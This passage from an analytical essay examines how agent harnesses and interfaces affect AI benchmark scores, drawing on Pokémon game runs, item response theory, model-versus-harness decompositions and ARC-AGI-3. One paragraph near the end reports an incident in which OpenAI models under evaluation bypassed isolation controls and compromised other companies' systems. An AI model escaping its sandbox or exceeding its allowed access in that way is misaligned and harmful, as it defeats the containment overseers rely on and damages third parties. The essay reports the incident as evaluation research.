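The Gemini harness also changed during the first run. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, the harness's developer modified it whenever difficulties arose. The second run used the finished harness and took 406.5 hours, almost exactly half as long as the first. Nobody changed the harness during that run, but it already contained fixes for places where the model had got stuck in the same game. GPT-5.5 had a similar advantage in *GUI vs. CLI*, where its commands had been fitted to the tasks.

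Labels such as "vision-only" didn't reliably describe what a model received. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. That one had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Some of the others were described as showing the model only the screen, but they copied the player character's coordinates from the game's data into every prompt. In one, the screenshot never reached the model.

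### The same models in two harnesses

Karten and colleagues set up a standard test to allow fairer comparisons. They describe each harness along five dimensions: the information it gives about the game, its tools, its memory, its feedback (how the agent checks its own actions) and any extra training of the model. The task is the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, with 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the agent thinks. An average human player takes 1 hour and 22 minutes.

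Without a harness, the best models available in 2025 completed close to 0% of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in conversations. In the organisers' own harness, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average to reach and beat the gym leader, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 6 to 21 hours.

This effect is huge, but it can't be called an interface handicap because the harness helped with almost everything at once. It supplied map data and a pathfinder, wrote a route plan, stored discoveries, and used separate model calls to check whether the agent had finished each objective. On a test of planning, some of this help would be an accommodation, but some would do the planning for the agent.

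Karten and colleagues' comparison of a specialized harness with general coding harnesses is more informative. Agents running in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI received the same screenshots, map, team and inventory data as those in the specialized harness, along with a pathfinder. They still lost track of the game over thousands of decisions and often made false assumptions about their progress. The same models succeeded in the specialized harness.

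Both kinds of harness gave the models similar access to the game, so poor access is unlikely to explain the failures. The models seem to have had an agency deficit, which the specialized harness made up for with better notes, more detailed plans and independent checks. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most, because they all changed together. The specialized harness also gave some help with perception, not just agency. To help the agent recover when it got stuck, one checking component compared its situation with accurate map data.

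Help with planning can be easy to overlook when a harness gives little help with vision. One team in the competition, Deepest, supplied no map from the game's data, and its pathfinder used only squares that the agent had already seen. But the agent also had pictures of the buildings it had to find and a guidebook with instructions on where to go next and which creature to choose. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and finished in 649 actions, the fewest of any team. This is good evidence that a fairly weak model could find its way with limited map information, but it does little to show that the model could have worked out where to go without the guidebook.

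Deepest ranked only fifth by time, finishing in 2 hours and 4 minutes. The winning team, Heatz, used 1,608 actions but finished in 40 minutes, because it had trained small neural networks that could act without waiting for a language model. If the organisers had paused the game while agents thought and ranked teams by number of actions, Deepest would have won.

The challenge also includes a separate battle contest, in which language models receive the state of the game as text. A harness that searches ahead through possible moves raised Gemma3-1B, a very small model, from 29% to 53% on a measure of its expected chance of beating a random opponent. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% without the harness. Looking ahead is a large part of playing well, so the harness took over some of the skill that the contest tests. Gemma3-1B's gain is therefore not clear evidence of a successful accommodation, even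 though it brought the model closer to Gemini 3 Flash.

### Finishing a game from screenshots

In March 2026, Karten and colleagues called a harness "a prerequisite for any progress" in their task. Three months later, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only raw screenshots and a "minimal" harness. The model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with helpful tools. The announcement didn't define "minimal" or give a step count, cost or number of attempts.

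qingze tried to reproduce the result in July 2026. Each turn, the harness sent Fable 5 one enlarged screenshot and the model's own notes. The model could press buttons or rewrite its notes, and every 20 turns the harness replaced the earlier conversation with a summary that the model had written. The game kept running throughout. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40.

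The run supports Anthropic's claim about the opening of the game and suggests that the help other harnesses supplied was no longer necessary there. But it was a single run, and a second might have been much faster or slower. The game was also a Chinese fan translation, which probably made the text harder to read.

Even a minimal harness can include much that its developer learned from earlier runs. qingze's instructions tell the model to compare each new screenshot with what it expected and to treat its notes as guesses. The second rule came from an earlier run, in which a smaller model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and then relied on them instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns. A person reading only the later turns of that log might have concluded that the model couldn't see. The new rule helps the model recover from bad notes without adding information about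 the game.

Notes don't help every model equally. Anthropic reports that when Fable 5 could keep notes in files while playing Slay the Spire, a card game, its performance improved three times more than that of the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the game 2048, weaker models gained most from *lmgame-Bench*'s memory module, but o3 wrote the lessons for them. Deciding what to write down is part of keeping track of a long task, so having models write their own notes can widen the gap between them, while giving them ready-made advice can narrow it.

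### The walkthrough was in the model

qingze was ready to publish the run as a simple success until a look through the logs. At turn 78, Fable 5 had just chosen its first creature. It wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle, and that it should then go north to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel and bring it back. None of this had appeared on the screen. The rival picked Charmander on the next turn, and the parcel turned up at turn 219, 141 turns after the model had named it.

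This could only have come from Fable 5's training data. The internet has many guides to FireRed and the 1990s games it is based on, and a model that has learned them has something like a walkthrough to follow. Fable 5 also wrote "Pallet Town" and "Viridian" in its notes while the screen showed the Chinese names. Its instructions were not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games, but a model can't easily avoid recognizing material it has learned.

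Interface changes range from a larger picture to a list of objectives, and those near the end of that range tell the agent where things are and what to do next. Even if a harness leaves this information out, the model may supply it from memory. Fable 5 still had to read menus, steer around obstacles and win battles, so it must have been using the screenshots. But it needed less from them than a player in an unfamiliar world, who would have to find the towns and notice which errand advanced the story. It also needed to plan less, because it already knew the order of events.

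Memory can hide an interface handicap even in a well-designed experiment. Suppose a route has ten forks, each with a sign, and one wrong turn ends the attempt. Agent G has never seen the route but reads signs shown as images correctly 98% of the time. Agent H reads them correctly only 60% of the time, but it has memorized the route and recalls the right turn 98% of the time. It follows its memory whenever it has one. An evaluator tests both agents with the signs as images and then as text, which both read perfectly.

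| | Agent G finishes | Agent H finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar route, signs as images | 82% | 82% |
| Familiar route, signs as text | 100% | 82% |
| New route, signs as images | 82% | 0.6% |
| New route, signs as text | 100% | 100% |

On the familiar route, text helps Agent G but not Agent H. The evaluator would conclude that Agent H has no trouble reading signs, when it actually reads them much worse than Agent G. The handicap shows up only on the new route. A familiar route could hide a planning deficit in the same way, if an agent remembers what to do next but couldn't work it out.

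qingze had an informal version of the new route. The same model and harness, again in Chinese, played Pokémon Crystal, which is set mainly in a different region. Fable 5 spent 763 turns, including restarts, and never got past Route 29, near the beginning of the game. It correctly worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb them, and it methodically tried the gaps, but it didn't find the way through. qingze concludes that the model plays well where its memory is detailed.

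That may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Route 29 might simply be harder to read from a screenshot than the first routes of FireRed, and a single obstacle can use up an entire run. Crystal is also old and popular, with plenty of guides of its own. Judging from the logs, Fable 5 seemed to know its general objectives but not the details of the route, and nobody has measured how much it remembered of either game.

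Memory is also unlikely to fully explain Fable 5's success. Guides to FireRed were online long before the earlier Claude models that struggled with it, and those models often had maps and pathfinders as well. Something else must have improved, whether vision, keeping track of progress, or the ability to use remembered facts. But larger models tend to remember more, so some of the improvement could still be better recall.

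### Checking for memory

*lmgame-Bench* tries to detect memorized knowledge in two games. In Ace Attorney, a courtroom mystery, models whose answers resembled fan transcripts of the game tended to score higher. This relationship disappeared after the researchers masked the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason explicitly. For Super Mario Bros., they asked models to put shuffled frames from the first level in order. A few models partly succeeded, but they weren't consistently the ones that played well. This second check is less convincing because a model that can't sort the frames might still remember where the first pit is.

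Testing on games that no model has seen is more direct. *VideoGameBench* keeps three of its ten games secret for this purpose. In 2025 every model scored zero on all three, but the models also scored zero on nearly all the public games, so the comparison could not show whether memory helped. The comparison would be more useful now that a model can finish a whole game.

qingze proposes another test, a version of a familiar Pokémon game with its map rearranged. A model that relies on its eyes should do about as well as before, and one that relies on its memory should walk confidently in the wrong direction. However, a rearranged map does more than take the memorized route away. It makes that memory misleading, so the agent has to notice the conflict and stop trusting what it knows. The PokéAgent organisers saw a mild form of this problem when they let their agent consult Pokémon wikis. It sometimes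 played worse, because it found contradictory information or followed advice meant for a different version of the game. An agent could therefore fail on the rearranged map even though it sees and plans well, and a wholly new map would be a cleaner test of either skill.

How much this matters depends on the claim. An agent can legitimately rely on a remembered route to finish FireRed, just as an office agent can rely on knowing where to find "Duplicate Slide" in LibreOffice. But to support a claim that the agent can find its way around an unfamiliar place, an evaluator should test it somewhere it has never seen, both with and without the extra help.

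## How can scores from many models separate the model from its interface?

A single model's results can't show whether other models would gain as much from the same help. With scores from many models, evaluators can use the differential boost test, which researchers use on pupils, to check whether a new interface gives the largest gains to the models that need it most. But a model that reads screens badly often plans badly too, which can make a real handicap look small.

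### Why a small gain can hide a large handicap

Suppose an agent passes a task only if it copes with the interface and also has the skill under test. Let *A* (access) be the chance that it copes with the interface, and *T* the chance that it would pass if the interface caused no trouble. If the two are independent, its success rate is

*S* = *A* × *T*.

A perfect accommodation raises *A* to 1 and leaves *T* alone, so the score rises from *A* × *T* to *T*. The gain is

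*T* − *A* × *T* = *T*(1 − *A*).

The gain therefore depends on the target skill as well as on access. Three invented agents show how much this matters:

| | *A* | *T* | Screenshot score | Score with perfect access | Gain in points | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent J | 0.4 | 0.9 | 36% | 90% | 54 | 2.5 |
| Agent K | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8% | 20% | 12 | 2.5 |
| Agent L | 0.8 | 0.9 | 72% | 90% | 18 | 1.25 |

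Agents J and K have equally poor access, and each loses 60% of the score it would otherwise get. But the accommodation raises Agent J's score by 54 points and Agent K's by only 12, because Agent K fails most tasks even with perfect access. Agent L has much less trouble with the interface than Agent K and still gains more points. An evaluator who compared Agents K and L would find that the accommodation helped Agent K less, even though Agent K needed it more, and might wrongly reject the accommodation.

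The ratio of the two scores is 1/*A*, which doesn't depend on *T*, so it correctly groups J and K together. But ratios are unreliable when scores are low. On 100 tasks, Agent K could easily pass 5 or 11 by screenshot instead of 8. If it passed 20 with perfect access, the ratio would be 4.0 or 1.8.

### When access and skill don't simply multiply

The formula assumes that an agent can't make up for poor access with something else. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls two abilities compensatory if one can make up for a lack of the other, as when someone recognizes a friend by voice instead of by face. Similarly, an agent that remembers the route through a game can make up for misreading the signs.

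The formula also fails when agents can recover from errors. Suppose an agent sometimes notices that it has misread the screen or missed a button, and then gets one more try. If good planners are also good at noticing, Agent J might notice 90% of the time and Agent K 20%. Agent J's chance of getting past the interface rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.62, but Agent K's rises only to 0.45. Their screenshot scores become 55% and 9%, and the ratios become 1.6 and 2.2. Agent J now appears to read screens better than Agent K, although both make mistakes equally often on the first try.

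Access and skill may also vary together across tasks, because complicated tasks tend to have crowded screens. Suppose *A* and *T* are both 0.7 on half the tasks and both 0.1 on the rest. Each averages 0.4, so the formula gives a score of 16%, but the agent actually passes 25%. Perfect access would raise its score by 15 points instead of 24, because many of its misreadings occur on tasks it would have failed anyway.

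Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, similarly assumes that the stages of an evaluation fail independently. Under that assumption, if writing the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of a test's validity respectively, at most 42% remains. Caban warns that the failures may not be independent when one company's models do all three jobs.

### Measuring access without the benchmark

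An examiner can look up Sue's eyesight before the test, but evaluators rarely have a comparable record for a model. Inferring poor access from a model's gain under the new interface is circular if the evaluator then cites the same gain as evidence that the interface is a valid accommodation. Sorting models by size doesn't solve the problem, since small models may be worse at both seeing and planning.

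Evaluators can measure access separately by asking an agent questions about single screens and testing it on single controls, then use the result to predict the gain from an accommodation. If these tests put Agent K's access at 0.4, a pure accommodation should raise its score from 8% to about 20%. A rise to 50% would suggest that the new interface also did some of the planning, or that the access tests missed something.

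These tests need to be precise, because small error rates compound over a long task. Over 30 interactions with no recovery from errors, 97% accuracy on each gives an *A* of about 0.40 and 99% gives 0.74. A hundred questions about screenshots would not reliably distinguish 97% accuracy from 99%.

### Two skills and two interfaces

Evaluators can also look at which tests rank models similarly. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) calls every test a "trait-method unit" because its score reflects both the trait it measures and the method it uses. To separate the two, researchers need at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

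For agents, the traits could be planning and memory, and the methods could be a screenshot interface and a text interface. Many models would take all four tests. The figures in the table below are invented. They show the correlation between each pair of tests, where 1 means scores rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how closely a test's scores match when the test is repeated.

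| | Planning, screenshot | Memory, screenshot | Planning, text | Memory, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, screenshot | (0.90) | | | |
| Memory, screenshot | 0.75 | (0.88) | | |
| Planning, text | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.92) | |
| Memory, text | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.50 | (0.90) |

Tests that share neither skill nor interface correlate at only 0.22 and 0.25. The two planning tests correlate at 0.45 and the two memory tests at 0.40, which is some evidence that each pair measures a common skill. But the two screenshot tests correlate at 0.75, although one is supposed to measure planning and the other memory. A model's score on either seems to depend largely on how well it uses the screen. Campbell and Fiske would estimate the interface's effect by comparing 0.75 with the correlations of about 0.24 between planning and memory tests that use different interfaces.

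They also expect the skills to show the same pattern of correlations under each method. Checking this requires measuring at least three skills, since two have only one correlation between them.

Campbell and Fiske found that method effects were very common in psychology. In a 1937 study of animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as the correlation between repeated measurements of a single drive. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box. The wheel was probably measuring how much each animal liked to run.

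Few AI benchmarks come in matched versions like these, so *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to 56 existing benchmarks and 53 models. It uses single questions instead of agent tasks. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, using the same scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did.

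High correlations across models are also weaker evidence than they might seem, because a newer, larger model tends to be better at nearly everything, so even unrelated tests may rank models alike. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not remove the effect of this general ability. Correlations can also miss a handicap that all models share. If every model lost exactly 30 points by using screenshots, no correlation in the table would change.

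The other difficulty is sample size. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0.11 to 0.70, and it would be wider if many of the models were closely related. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) correct the correlations for measurement error and add formal tests of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, but their example uses data from 18,047 people.

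### Putting agents and tasks on one scale

Item response theory uses each task's result instead of only the totals. The data form a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats each row of an agent benchmark as a model and harness together, so an "ability" estimated from the row partly reflects the harness.

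The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*. If *P* is the chance that the agent passes the task, then

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = θ − *b*.

The left side is the log odds of passing. When ability equals difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance of passing. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

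The abilities and difficulties aren't known beforehand, so a computer estimates them by finding the values that would make the observed passes and failures most likely. Passing half of a hard set of tasks then indicates more ability than passing half of an easy set. *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that once the difficulties are known, researchers can estimate ability from only some of the tasks.

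The Rasch model on its own can't identify an interface handicap, because it gives each agent a single ability score, which both misreading screens and planning badly lower. It also assumes that a task's difficulty doesn't depend on what the agent does, which Stanford AIMS Lab points out may not hold for interactive tasks. An agent that closes a file without saving makes the rest of its task harder, while one that recovers well from mistakes may never face that harder version.

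### Model or harness?

Researchers can split an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the harness. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) adds the two parts together, which assumes that a good harness helps every model equally on the log-odds scale. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found evidence against that assumption on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. In six of their nine tests, the difference between two harnesses depended on the model. For example, GPT-4o passed 26% of tasks in a harness from the company EPAM and 38% in one called Agentless, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in EPAM's harness.

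Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tests the assumption by adding a term for each particular pairing:

log odds of passing = model + harness + pairing − task difficulty.

With a model effect of 1.0, a harness effect of 0.5, a pairing effect of −0.3 and a difficulty of 0.7, the log odds of passing are 0.5, or a 62% chance. Bulut treats the effects as random, meaning that each kind follows a bell curve around zero. The width of each curve shows how much of the variation between agents comes from models, harnesses or pairings.

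Bulut analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, with 83,000 task results, and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 62,682 attempts at 89 tasks in a computer terminal.

| Runs | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 in the connected core | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 98 in the connected core | 91% | 5% | 4% |

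The connected core contains only models that ran in at least two harnesses and harnesses that ran at least two models. This restriction matters because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appeared in a single harness. If a model and a harness appear only with each other, we can't tell from their score which one was responsible for the result. The core is more trustworthy but small, so the 95% interval for the harness's 14% share is wide, from 2% to 39%.

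Bulut tested whether model and harness effects simply add together by removing the pairing term and measuring how much worse the equation fitted. If pairings made no difference, the test statistic would rarely exceed about 4. It was 185 in the SWE-bench core and 181 in the Terminal-Bench core, so the effect of a harness depends on the model it is paired with.

Bulut considers the departure small, but it can change a single agent's score a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a typical pairing effect was about 0.54 units, enough to move a 50% success rate to 63%. Pairing effects make up a small share of the variation mainly because the models differ so much, with success rates from 0.4% to 79.2%. If model variation in the SWE-bench core were a tenth as large and nothing else changed, the model's share would fall from 81% to 31%, and the harness's would rise from 14% to 51%. The harness may therefore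 matter more to someone choosing between this year's best models than its 14% share suggests.

The pairing term also includes more than how well a harness suits a model. Liu and colleagues list three submissions that combined EPAM's harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 problems. Since the labels were the same, the difference must come from something else, such as a new version of the harness. Bulut also found two runs with corrupted result files, which would have made the pairing variance more than five times as large if they had been left in.

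The choice of scale can also create an apparent pairing effect. Agents J and K have the same access, but on the log-odds scale perfect access raises Agent J's score by 2.8 units and Agent K's by 1.1. An additive equation would need a pairing term to fit this difference, even though the screenshot interface doesn't suit Agent K any better than Agent J.

Scores in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) illustrate how the choice of scale affects such comparisons. Across three harnesses, the best and worst scores were 97.7% and 96.0% for Kimi K3, and 91.6% and 84.1% for Inkling. The gap between best and worst is more than four times as large for Inkling in percentage points, but only about 1.3 times as large in log odds, because Kimi K3's scores were so close to 100%.

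Bulut's results cover only coding agents, and a harness includes prompts, retries and tools as well as an interface, so the 14% doesn't estimate how much agents lose by using screenshots. The data are also observational, and teams choose models and harnesses together, so the shares don't measure the effect of swapping either one. The same equation could include an interface term if many models did the same tasks by screenshot and by text. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of screens with commands has that design, but only three models did the tasks both ways.

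### Do rankings survive a change of harness?

If a harness halves every agent's score, their ranking stays the same. Ndzomga (2026) argues in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that rankings are more trustworthy than absolute scores partly for this reason. The study covers eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses and tests whether a subset of tasks can predict how agents would do on the full benchmark.

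When Ndzomga predicted results for one agent at a time, with other agents in the same harness still in the data, the best methods achieved an average rank correlation of 0.95 and an *R*² of 0.90. An *R*² of 1 means that the predicted scores were perfect, and 0 means that they were no better than always guessing the average. When Ndzomga held out a whole harness, the predicted rankings were nearly as accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the predicted scores were much less accurate, with an *R*² of 0.65.

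This is only indirect evidence that models keep their order when they move to a new harness. Ndzomga compared predicted and actual results for the same agents, not one model's results in two harnesses. Most of the benchmarks also had only two harnesses and between 13 and 38 agents.

In Bulut's data, when two models had both run in the same two harnesses, their ranking reversed from one harness to the other in 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gap between them was small both times. Bulut also estimated the effects of 25 models on Terminal-Bench without using any runs from a standard harness called Terminus 2. These estimates correlated at 0.95 with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2.

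Switching from screenshots to text could change rankings more if models differ greatly in how well they read screens. Suppose one model has an *A* of 0.5 and a *T* of 0.9, and another has an *A* of 0.9 and a *T* of 0.6. The second scores higher with screenshots, 54% to 45%, but lower with perfect access, 60% to 90%. Even a stable ranking doesn't rule out an interface handicap, because the interface may be halving every model's score.

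### Few models and many tasks

Educational tests usually have far more test-takers than questions, but AI benchmarks tend to have more tasks than agents. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 14 agents and 812 tasks for WebArena, a web benchmark, and 77 agents and 369 tasks for OSWorld. Evaluators can therefore measure each agent precisely while learning little about how models differ in general.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions to test how well four estimation tools recovered the true values. Traditional tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of task difficulty when there were few models, or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Clusters of very similar models could easily cause abilities to depart from a bell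 curve.

Tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails cause another problem. The results set no limit on how easy or hard such a task might be, so the basic Rasch model can't give it a finite difficulty. Bulut avoids this by treating task difficulties as random effects too, which pulls extreme estimates toward the average. But these tasks still can't help tell the agents apart. Liu and colleagues found that the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified all solved the same 285 problems and all failed another 51, leaving 164 that distinguished them.

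Adding tasks doesn't make up for having too few models and harnesses. In Bulut's simulated leaderboards of 15 models and six harnesses, the average correlation between estimated and true harness effects ranged from 0.95 in good conditions to 0.57 when harnesses differed little and the effects of particular model-harness pairings were large. Testing more of the possible pairings improved the estimates, but going from 200 tasks to 500 helped little.

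An evaluator with a fixed budget could therefore run fewer tasks and use the savings to test more models with both interfaces. Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the rankings. To compare interfaces, the evaluator should choose those tasks using results from both. If half the agents pass a task using screenshots, the other half may have failed only because they couldn't read the screen, and every agent might pass it using text.

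## Which interface should an evaluation use, and what should it report?

Testing every model with two interfaces roughly doubles the cost, and the two scores may lead to different conclusions. Which score matters more depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone buying an agent to do office work through a screen needs a different test than someone checking whether a model could carry out a cyberattack.

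### Work done through a screen

Suppose a clinic books its appointments in an old Windows program that accepts no commands and has no usable accessibility tree. Any agent the clinic buys will have to read the screen and click, so the test should require both. It should also use the clinic's screen size, time limits and software version. If the clinic is about to switch to a program that accepts commands, the test should use commands instead.

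A good score with a text interface could measure planning accurately and still poorly predict how the agent will do at the clinic. Lovett describes the same tension in human testing, where a score earned with an accommodation may not carry over to situations without it. For example, in a 2015 study, 449 medical students who had taken the US admission test with extra time later passed their licensing exams less often than 76,262 who had taken it under standard conditions.

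In *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that the researchers didn't know which students also had extra time on the licensing exams. In a survey of US medical schools, examiners turned down over half of the students who had accommodations at school and asked for them on the licensing exams. More than a third of those students then failed. So the admission scores may have been accurate, and the students may have done worse later because they lost their extra time. Or the extra time may have inflated those scores, as it seems to have done on the SAT.

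Law schools face a similar problem. According to an abstract quoted in the forum thread *LSAC Reports on Accommodated Test-taking*, extra-time scores on the law school admission test tend to overpredict first-year grades. Evaluators of agents can settle such questions more easily because they can remove an agent's accessibility tree and have it repeat the same task, while a student can't be sent through law school twice.

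### What a model could do with better tools

An interface handicap is most harmful in a test of dangerous capabilities, because it makes the model look safer than it is. Agent A finished 22% of its tasks, but would have finished 74% with perfect perception and control. If a company had promised to add safeguards once a model reached 50%, it would release Agent A without them, and someone else could build a better interface later. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a restrictive harness can cap a model's measured ability. The evaluator should use the strongest interface that a determined user could plausibly build, as long as it doesn't contain the answers.

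METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, has guidelines for bringing out a model's full abilities, a process called capability elicitation. Evaluators improve the agent on practice tasks and then run it on separate test tasks. They also correct easily fixable failures during the final test. The guidelines divide failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do in the final test |
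|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the instructions | Repair it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The agent gets distracted and forgets its goal | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the practice tasks |
| Trade-off | The browsing tool leaves out an important part of one web page | Either repair it, or try to fix such problems on the practice tasks and leave what remains |

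The guidelines call a failure spurious if a small fix for it would work on nearly any set of tasks. This is a different distinction from the one between interface handicaps and agency deficits. For example, an agent that submits its work unchecked with plenty of budget left seems to have an agency deficit, but the guidelines count the failure as spurious because a reminder in the harness could fix it. Sonnet 4.5's tendency to stop before pressing "Save" would therefore do little to reassure someone worried about what the model could do.

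A browsing tool that omits part of a page clearly causes an interface handicap, but the guidelines don't automatically excuse it. Like the commands that GPT-5.5 repaired in *GUI vs. CLI*, a repair written for that page might not help anywhere else.

Counting failures as successes gives evaluators a lot of discretion. To limit it, evaluators following the guidelines describe every failed run so that a third party can review their decisions. They also compare practice and test scores, since a much lower test score suggests they fitted the harness to the practice tasks. METR acknowledges that finding and correcting failures by hand can take a lot of work. Its researchers based the three categories on experience and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when they wrote the guidelines.

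The harness can also change what an agent tends to do. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation bypassed isolation controls and compromised other companies' systems. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that this tendency could be more than 100 times weaker in its production harness, with the production system prompt, than in its research setup. Evaluators should use the production harness to predict how the released product will behave, and test the model without the production restraints to learn what it could do if someone else ran it.

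### Comparing models

To compare models, evaluators should give them all the same interface and then check whether the ranking holds with a second one. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four general-purpose harnesses with four models on six benchmarks. The best harness depended on both the model and the benchmark, so a single shared harness can favour one model by accident.

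Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether each run ended normally and left something for the checker to score. A run can end normally with the wrong answer, or crash after the agent has done enough to earn credit. Recording how runs end is useful because a model that often crashes may only need a bug fix.

A shared harness can also put every model at a disadvantage. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages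 instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison on games the foundation doesn't publish. In the standard harness, the model has to write notes about anything it will need later. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and summarizing long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
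|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's reasoning effort barely matters in these games when it runs with OpenAI's features, though someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that it matters a great deal. At maximum effort, Astra also cost less to run with the features ($17,332) than without them ($26,098).

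Whether the standard harness creates an interface handicap depends on whether note-taking is a target skill. ARC Prize lists four things the benchmark tests: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Memory isn't on the list, although a player can hardly model a game without remembering what happened in it. The foundation keeps the standard harness because it believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

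### Comparing models with people

When comparing models with people, the evaluator should give both the same information and time, but the formats can differ. In ARC-AGI-3, people see a coloured grid, while the models in OpenAI's experiment received each frame as text describing the same squares. ARC Prize gives people the same actions as the models, through buttons and keys. The score counts actions instead of seconds, so thinking slowly doesn't affect it.

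With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median includes only people who completed the level, so it is probably harder to beat than the performance of everyone who tried.

Memory is harder to match. The human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the harness with OpenAI's features is arguably closer to the human test in this respect than the standard one. Astra also played in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, since the people it tested couldn't run code.

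### Should evaluators test the model alone?

Some researchers want models to work mostly without specialized tools. *ARC-AGI-3* announced that the official scores would use no harness, only the same short prompt for every model. It argues that a harness contains the intelligence of the people who built it. As an extreme example, a program that replays human moves scores 100% on the public games.

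The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers designed harnesses around three of the 25 public games, then tested them on the full set. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. Some people who followed the Pokémon runs had made the same objection, that too much help turns a test of the model into a test of the harness.

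The opposing view is that evaluations should test a model with its harness, because it will never be deployed alone. OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations whose settings match real use. Gertler and colleagues argue that a language model becomes an agent only when something else supplies memory and tools. If so, no agent score belongs to the model alone. They cite a test of phone-app programming in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. With 50 tasks, that is one success against six, so the difference could be partly luck, but it would still matter to anyone choosing between the two products.

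The 0% and 97.1% results are a good reason to keep tailor-made harnesses out of a test of general ability, but not to exclude help that works everywhere, such as letting a model retain its own reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* also concludes from the 97.1% that perception and interface format were not limiting the models' performance. One game can't establish that for the others, and OpenAI later tripled a score just by changing how the harness handled the conversation.

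A model can't really be tested without a harness, because some software has to determine which earlier messages the model sees. The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model.

The two sides have since moved closer together. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* includes a response from ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, who rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize's testing policy now provides for separate, labelled results from both harnesses.

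### Harnesses go out of date

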